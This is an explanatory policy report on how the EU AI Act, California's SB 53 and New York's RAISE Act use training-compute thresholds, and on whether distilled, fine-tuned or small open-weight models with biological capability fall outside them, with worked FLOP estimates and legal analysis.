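# Small open AI models with biological capability and the compute thresholds in AI law

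## Training compute, distillation and open weights

AI laws in the European Union and two US states classify models largely by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on the developers of such models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Many of the capable models that developers publish for anyone to download fall below these thresholds. Researchers disagree about whether such models could help someone make a biological weapon, and about whether laws based on training compute would cover them if they could.

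A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. All of this is simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. For example, the Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

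Regulators are drawn to training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler add practical advantages: a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets, and small developers rarely reach the thresholds because that much compute is so expensive. However, training compute may not show how capable a model is in biology. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks taken together and does not reliably predict performance on any single one.

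### Two ways to estimate it

Developers seldom publish a FLOP count, so outsiders work it out from other figures. One method counts the operations. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for the pass that produces a prediction (the forward pass). The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the reason: the algorithm has to compute one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the signals that travel between the model's layers, and each costs about as much as a forward pass. Two operations plus four make six:

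training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, in 2024. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) lists it with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP. The EU threshold is about 14 times higher, and the threshold in the two state laws is about 139 times higher. About 3,800 A100 chips running at full speed would need a week to complete this training run.

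The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI suggests using 30% when no better estimate is available. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with one billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates that training used 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the figure would be about 4×10^23. Both figures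 are of the same order as the training compute of Llama 3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters, so training compute cannot be determined from parameter count alone.

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06×10^25. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size can affect the status of a model just under a threshold, but not that of a model 14 times below it.

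A larger uncertainty is which operations to count in the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes this as an open problem because there is no standard method, and each statute has its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* agrees with the Commission on one detail, that every operation counts the same whatever the numerical precision of the chip's arithmetic.

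### Distillation and algorithmic efficiency

Distillation is the training of a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers, explanations and worked solutions, and the developer trains the student on that text as if it were ordinary data. A closer form of imitation uses the teacher's scores for every possible next token. These hold more information than the finished text because they show which alternatives the teacher rated as nearly right. Meta used this form for Llama 3.2 1B. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that built on the model, reports that Meta incorporated the scores of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models during pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text.

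A student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but the Commission's guidelines expressly let developers leave that compute out of the student's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and selling only the student.

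Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. That figure deserves some caution because it rests partly on the observation that student models can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, which gives a tenfold reduction only if the student performs as well as the teacher. In their direct comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without distillation, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. They also note that the experiments behind such numbers had other purposes.

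Generating the training text also takes compute, which the Commission does count when the text is not public. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with 405 billion parameters uses about 8×10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, more than the entire training run of Llama 3 8B. For a student the size of Llama 3 8B, generating the text and training on it would together take about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, about 15% of the EU threshold.

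Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Developers can improve it with cleaner data, better model designs or better training procedures, without needing a teacher model. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on it. Further training on well-chosen synthetic examples raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, and used only about 2% as much compute as its original training. Erben and colleagues also warn that small models of this kind seem to lack the flexibility across subjects that larger ones have. In biology, a developer might therefore raise a small model's score on a narrow test without making it much use to someone with a real laboratory problem, or might make it quite useful in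 one narrow area while its general ability stays modest.

Efficiency gains also raise the capability of models trained at or just below a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* extends the point to post-training, the further training that follows the first long run on general text. If post-training continues to give large gains for little compute, a future model could use a fraction of the threshold amount and still far exceed the capabilities legislators had in mind.

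### Open weights

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these controls over every copy run outside its own servers.

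A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It can delete the original page, but the copies remain on machines it does not know about, and their owners can pass them on. Changing the licence for later versions does not affect the files already in circulation. Modified versions also multiply quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 for Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A later safety fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and the people a regulator worries about most have no reason to.

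A duty to test a closed model can still do some good after launch, because the developer can act on the results. An open-weight model has to be tested before its weights are published, and the test has to allow for what others may later do to the model. Some evaluators therefore use worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train the model further themselves to find the most it could be made to do.

### Small models and sub-threshold models

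A model can fall below a law's compute threshold and still be enormous, because the threshold applies to counted training compute and "small" refers to the number of parameters. Debates about open models often treat "small" and "below the threshold" as the same thing.

The mixture-of-experts design explains much of the gap. Such a model has many specialised parts and activates only a few of them for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models of this kind. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens. That gives about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Counting all 284 billion parameters would give 5.5×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. V4-Pro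 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives about 9.7×10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Estimated training compute | Against 10^25 (EU) | Against 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion (all) | 7.2×10^23 | 14 times below | 139 times below |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 2.5×10^24 | 4 times below | 40 times below |
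| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 9.7×10^24 | too close to call | 10 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 3.8×10^25 | almost 4 times above | 2.6 times below |

The DeepSeek figures cover pre-training only. DeepSeek then trained separate expert versions for mathematics, coding and other fields and distilled them into one model. Any of that work that counts would push V4-Pro closer to the EU threshold or over it. Both V4 models are open-weight, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro was roughly three to six months behind the best closed models of the time in reasoning. V4-Pro is much further below the California and New York thresholds, so a very large, freely downloadable model can be close to the leaders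 and still fall below the thresholds in both states.

Size still matters because people without money or institutional backing can more easily use a small model in secret. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good laptop, whereas V4-Pro needs expensive servers. But V4-Pro probably offers better help.

### Biological weapons and the three views

The three laws name biological weapons alongside chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Biology was a particular concern before AI. A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, so a few people with limited means could in principle do great harm. Nuclear weapons require rare materials that governments guard closely, but much biological equipment is also used in medicine and ordinary research, which makes it hard to control. Expertise is therefore one of the main barriers, and a language model might supply it. How much it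 can supply is uncertain, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and experience that written advice may not convey. Legislators also have reason to act early on biological risks, since penalties imposed after an epidemic would not undo the harm.

Some researchers argue that legal thresholds based on training compute miss openly released models that reach worrying performance in biology with less computation. They say distillation and efficiency gains are bringing dangerous capabilities to models below the thresholds, and that the best chance to regulate a model is before its weights are public.

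Others would keep the threshold as the trigger despite its faults. Heim and Koessler see it as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models for closer testing. They accept that some models with little training compute could still pose significant risks. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 so that a regulator with limited staff can properly examine the ten or twenty most advanced models.

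More sceptical critics doubt that small open models add enough biological risk to need special rules, whatever the trigger. They judge risk by uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve with other resources, such as search engines and textbooks. On this view, a high score on a biology exam would not be enough to show that a model adds risk, since someone with a library and an internet connection may already be able to find the same answers.

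## What the EU, California and New York laws cover below their thresholds

The laws differ a good deal in what they require of models below their thresholds, and this determines whether they miss dangerous small models. The EU's AI Act has a lower tier of duties for models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of its 10^25 threshold, and the European Commission has written detailed rules on what compute to count when a developer distils or modifies a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose almost no duties on models below 10^26 FLOP. New York passed a clause on distilled models in 2025, but law firms have published conflicting accounts of whether it survived the March 2026 amendment.

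### The EU's lower tier

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", meaning whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or for free. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market, wherever the developer is based. An American or Chinese company that publishes open weights as part of its business is therefore a provider.

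Under the Act, a general-purpose model must be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard for a developer to check, so the Commission added an indicator based on training compute. A model will normally qualify if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

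The Commission allows exceptions to the indicator in both directions. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition because it does one narrow job. A model below 10^23 FLOP falls inside if it is exceptionally general. Models of weather or physical systems fall outside regardless of compute, because they do not generate language and can do only a few things. The same presumably applies to specialised models trained only on protein or DNA sequences. The EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly concern chatbots and similar models, and so does the rest of this discussion.

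Llama 3 8B used about seven times as much training compute as the indicator of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Most of the small open models in the dispute about biology are therefore already covered by the AI Act.

The Act places modest duties on their developers. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines lists the basic ones. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules), give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

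Open-source developers are exempt from most of these requirements. They need not write the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models or appoint a representative. They must still produce the copyright policy and the summary of training content, neither of which concerns biological weapons.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and cannot charge for access. The Commission disqualifies licences that allow only research use or that require extra permission once a product has many users. It accepts proportionate and objective restrictions on dangerous applications. A developer could therefore forbid weapons work and keep the exemption, although such a term would do little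 to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

A model's technical documentation includes its testing process and evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask to see it. A company that sells access to a closed model trained with 10^24 FLOP must keep this documentation ready, but a company that publishes the weights of an identical model is exempt. The Commission reasons that open release is itself a form of transparency. This is partly right, because anyone can download the weights and test them for biological capability. But outsiders can start testing only after release, when the weights can no longer be withdrawn.

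Losing the exemption would change little. The developer would have to document the model's development and testing, but only developers of models in the class above must evaluate them for large-scale risks and reduce the risks they find.

### The 10^25 presumption and a bar that moves

Providers of models in that class, called general-purpose models "with systemic risk", must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open-source developers too. DeepSeek would have to meet them if its MIT-licensed V4-Pro turned out to be just over 10^25 FLOP, but would probably need only the copyright policy and the training summary if the model were just under.

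Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The 10^25 threshold applies to the first condition, because the Act presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities.

In principle, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could belong to the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class because of its capabilities alone. The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it adopts one, according to its guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if it crosses the compute threshold or makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that trains a new model with 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to report it, even if the model gets an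 alarming score on a biology test.

A deeper difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission says it does not read this as a fixed level and expects the bar to rise as models improve.

Suppose that in 2025 only the best models could guide a user through some class of laboratory problem, and that evaluators considered this dangerous. A model with that ability was then near the frontier and had high-impact capabilities. Suppose that by 2027 a small open model can do the same, but the best models have moved far ahead. The ability is as dangerous as before and available to more people, but on the Commission's reading the small model lacks high-impact capabilities because it no longer matches the most advanced models. The Commission's phrase "amongst the most advanced models" sounds like an overall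 comparison, though a lawyer might argue for comparing models subject by subject, so that a model at the frontier in biology alone would qualify.

A model above the compute threshold can also become exempt as the most advanced models improve. When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, but the Commission will not accept safety measures as grounds for exemption. The provider of a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP has a better chance of winning this argument each year, whatever the model can do in biology. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, although the Commission can later designate the model.

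The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A risk that an older or smaller model also poses fits this wording badly, even if it could kill a great many people.

The EU's 10^25 threshold is still in force. Article 51 (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of evolving technology, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update.

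### How the EU counts a distilled model

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader "cumulative" figure, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex lists which compute to include and exclude.

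The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the total, including compute for discarded text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. Compute for publicly accessible synthetic data is excluded because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. On a literal reading, a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generated, though this would hardly be worthwhile for a small student model.

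Take a student with 8 billion parameters that another firm trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them private text from a teacher. The teacher has 50 billion active parameters, and its own training used 5×10^25 FLOP. The count is:

generating the text: 2 × (50×10^9) × 10^12 = 1×10^23 FLOP

training the student: 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP

cumulative total: 8.2×10^23 FLOP

This total is about one-twelfth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had discarded nine samples for every one it kept, generation would have taken 10^24 FLOP and the total would be about 1.7×10^24, or about a sixth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the teacher would have to generate about 93 trillion private tokens, six times the student's entire training set. Counting synthetic data makes the total more accurate, but it will rarely change a small model's legal status.

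The student is an ordinary general-purpose model because the Commission does not count the compute used to train its teacher, or "parent", model. Counting it would bring the student's total to about 5.1×10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold.

This exclusion applies when the student learns from the teacher's outputs. If a developer instead merges existing models or starts training from an earlier model's weights, the Commission counts the compute used to produce those weights. The teacher's 5×10^25 FLOP would therefore apparently count toward a student that started as a trimmed copy of the teacher, but not toward one trained on the teacher's text, even though the two might have much the same biological knowledge.

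### When the same company makes both models

A separate rule applies when the teacher and the student come from the same developer. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

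On this view, a student that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model is a further stage of that model and is subject to the full duties. That would close much of the private-teacher loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos described, because selling the student would put the teacher on the market.

It is less clear how far the rule goes. The Commission says that a lifecycle starts with a large pre-training run, and the student in the example has its own run of 15 trillion tokens, 14 trillion of which did not come from the teacher. A company could reasonably argue that the student is a new model with its own lifecycle, and that the annex lets it leave out the teacher's compute. The annex excludes the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently expected that parent and student might sometimes be the same model, but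 the annex does not explain how to add up the total when they are.

The case for treating a teacher and its student as one model seems strong when a company starts from the teacher's weights or presents the student as the small version of one product. It is weaker for a student trained from scratch with some help from the teacher. The Commission says its guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the question may stay open until a company contests it.

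Another passage may apply directly to the hidden teacher. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it supplies to others. Generating training text for a commercial student might count as such a process. The company would then have to meet the full duties for the teacher, possibly including biology tests, but not necessarily any duties for the downloadable student.

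### Modifications by others and the one-third rule

People constantly modify open models made by others, and the Commission did not want each of them to become a provider. It considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, and the modification must use more than one third of the compute that went into training the original.

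A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 otherwise. A company that passes the one-third mark on a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for its modified version. For an ordinary model, its duties cover only the modification and include summarizing the new training data.

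The Commission says it chose a relative figure because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a single absolute figure would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach one third, and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

The one-third figure allows a great deal of further training for large models. A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is almost 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train that model further, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without reaching the indicator.

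Small modifications matter more for biology. Erben and colleagues' example from school mathematics shows how much a narrow ability can change with about 2% of the original compute. Biology may not behave the same way, but if it does, a threshold of one third of that compute would miss the change. The principle behind this indicator is broader, so the Commission could argue that a fine-tune that used little compute had changed a model's capabilities significantly. Even so, the modifier of an ordinary model would have only the ordinary duties, which include no test for biological risk.

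### Whether the guidelines changed in 2026

The rules on counting compute exist only in the guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without amending the Act. It is unclear whether it has done so. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, gives two dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, and either would suggest a new version.

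It describes the old content, with the same 10^23 indicator and the same exemption for open-source models. In late April 2026 the European Commission's *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), the Danish download page for the guidelines in all 24 official languages, still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and listed no newer version. The Commission's FAQ from the same month repeated the figures of 10^23, 10^25 and one third. The April date probably records an update to a web page, and "18 July 2026" looks like a slip for 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed duties for other kinds of AI systems, and Mayer Brown's list of its changes contains nothing on which models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk.

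The AI Office therefore appears to be applying the July 2025 rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, which gives Meta another year for Llama 3.1 405B.

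### California

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (statute text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

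Counting later training toward the threshold matters because developers now do a lot of it. A company that uses 9×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning crosses the 10^26 threshold. The rule makes no practical difference for a model such as V4-Pro, since DeepSeek would have to use about nine times the original compute on further training to cross it.

The statute's definitions do not mention distillation or synthetic data. A student with its own parameters is more naturally treated as a different model than as a "material modification" of the frontier model it was distilled from, though the latter reading is arguable. The statute also has no equivalent of the EU's broad notion of a lifecycle. The definition of a "frontier developer" depends on the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads a model trained with 2×10^26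 FLOP and adds 1% more compute would therefore probably not become a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 FLOP itself, even though the modified model's total is about twice that threshold.

SB 53 requires every developer above the threshold to publish a basic report when it releases a new model, with facts such as its intended uses and supported languages, and to report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and publish its weights without having to tell the public about its biological risks, although it could not lawfully make materially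 false or misleading statements about them.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition lists expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon as one way this can happen. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is close to the sceptics' idea of uplift. Information available only from other foundation models is not excluded.

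SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only frontier models. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP helped someone make a weapon that killed thousands of people, the event would not meet that definition. The law encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving their smaller models, but does not require it. This encouragement does not apply to companies that make only small models, because they are not frontier developers.

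In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But the department must ensure that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier of AI development. It may recommend a new compute threshold, but it would have a hard time recommending that the law cover small models.

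### New York's clause on distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 went further than California's law. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for the distillation cost more than 5 million dollars. Distillation meant training a smaller model on a larger model or on its output, to give the smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities. The EU's AI Act has no such rule, and the larger model's training compute does not count towards the smaller model's total.

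JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that the distillation clause applied only if the teacher was itself a frontier model, meaning it had used more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars of compute. Distilling a model just below 10^26 operations did not count, however capable the teacher was.

The 5-million-dollar condition translates into FLOP only with an assumed price. At 2 dollars for an hour on an Nvidia H100, and with the Commission's figures for the chip's speed and utilisation, the sum works out as follows:

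5,000,000 dollars ÷ 2 dollars per hour = 2.5 million chip-hours

2.5×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989×10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 4.5×10^24 FLOP

Five million dollars buys about 2.7×10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.5×10^24 at 50%. The 8-billion-parameter student, at 8.2×10^23 FLOP, would cost roughly 1.5 million dollars at 30% utilisation and 0.9 million at 50%, so the clause would have missed it even if its teacher had been a frontier model. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens with 4.5×10^24 FLOP would have about 50 billion parameters. The clause would therefore have covered fairly large students of the very largest models, but not students small enough to run on a laptop.

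The compute allowed under a dollar threshold also changes with prices. If the price of an H100-hour halves, 5 million dollars buys twice the compute, and a student model needs twice as many FLOP before the law applies. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would similarly let more capable student models stay below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act no longer includes its clause on models made by distillation, though secondary accounts conflict on this. An article in the National Law Review, describing the law as it would stand after the 2026 amendments, says that it still covers these models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a definition that does not mention distillation.

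The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it. The new definition of a frontier model is almost word for word California's, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the counting of later fine-tuning. It doesn't mention distillation or set any condition about compute cost. The National Law Review article seems to have combined the new revenue threshold with the old definition of a model. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because the RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, the old distillation clause will never have applied to anyone.

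New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue tier and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It is stricter than SB 53 in places, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report that must include any changes to the law it recommends. None of the act's provisions apply to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

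### Three models under the three laws

The table compares how the rules apply to three models. The first is the student already described, which has 8 billion parameters and a teacher that belongs to another firm. The second is an identical student made by the teacher's own developer. The third is an open-weight model that a company downloads and trains further on biology, using 1% of the original training compute. The table covers the case where all three developers publish their weights under a licence that qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption.

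| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of another firm's teacher, 8.2×10^23 FLOP | Ordinary general-purpose model: copyright policy and summary of training content | Not covered, about 120 times below 10^26 | Not covered, about 120 times below 10^26 |
| Same student, made by the teacher's developer | Arguably a stage of the teacher's model, with full systemic-risk duties; unsettled | Not covered; the teacher is also below 10^26 | Not covered; the teacher is also below 10^26 |
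| Biology fine-tune with 1% of the original compute | No duties for the company that fine-tunes; the original provider keeps its own | Not covered | Not covered |

Two distilled models could be identical, including in their biological knowledge, and their developers could still have very different duties in the EU. A company that distils its own large model may have to test the result for systemic risks and reduce them. An outsider that distils the same model through its public service has to produce two documents about data and copyright. If anything, the outsider's model is the greater worry, because the outsider may know less about the original model's hazards and has fewer staff to look for them.

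The California and New York laws don't cover the teacher in this example either, since its 5×10^25 FLOP is only half their threshold. At 2×10^26 FLOP, the teacher would be a frontier model and its developer a frontier developer, but if an outsider trained the student, only the student's own compute would count toward the student's total. New York's 2025 clause would not have covered the student either, since the distillation cost too little.

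The legal treatment of the fine-tune depends least on which model the company starts from. One per cent of the student's training compute is 7.2×10^21 FLOP, which would cost about 8,000 dollars at the same prices. One per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's is 3.8×10^23 FLOP, almost four times the amount that normally makes a new model general-purpose under the EU guidelines. It still creates no duties, because the one-third rule compares it with the much larger compute of the original. Meta would have the systemic-risk duties for its own model, and would have to consider how others might modify it. The Commission's one-third rule relies on the original provider being able to foresee the risks of smaller modifications. That is a lot to expect of an open-weight developer, who may never learn that a particular fine-tune exists.

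## The view that the laws leave out small models that matter

Those who think the compute thresholds miss dangerous models point to how capabilities spread. When a leading developer first achieves a capability, it uses more compute than the threshold, so the law applies and somebody has to assess the risks. Within a few years, better data and training methods let other developers reach the same capability with less compute. Distillation speeds this up by training their models on the first model's answers. If one of them publishes its model's weights, the capability stays available permanently. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models that have the capability.

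On this view, a model is dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, even if it doesn't match the best models. The AI Act's bar for high-impact capabilities instead rises as the most advanced models improve.

The claim that the laws cover a shrinking share of the models that matter is harder to establish than the critics' other claims, because the leading companies keep training new models above the thresholds. But a single downloadable model below the thresholds could be enough to cause the harm they fear, so their argument depends mostly on how soon such a model appears.

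### A tenfold fall in size

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, tries to measure how quickly ability moves into smaller models. Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six general tests, which cover reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given average score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and the trend was similar for each test separately. The paper dates from January 2026, but Puri consulted its online sources in May 2025, so the year of the tenfold fall probably ended around then.

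The best model on that leaderboard averaged 52%, so the finding is about models that are weak by current standards. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making them more useful.

For the compute thresholds, a bigger problem is that Puri measured size in parameters rather than training compute. A developer can make a small model better by training it on much more text, which uses more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 2 70B took 8.1×10^23 FLOP to train. Llama 3 8B, released a year later with about a ninth as many parameters, took almost as much, 7.2×10^23. This practice is widespread. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, training data per active parameter in these models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Training compute could therefore fall much less than tenfold when model size falls tenfold.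 Puri's result is better evidence of who can run a capable model at home than of which models a law covers.

Puri also estimated what an attacker would need to run such models in four kinds of campaign, each patterned on a real case:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company
- some 65,000 posts by fake accounts about the Brexit referendum
- telephone scams in a cloned voice
- about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail

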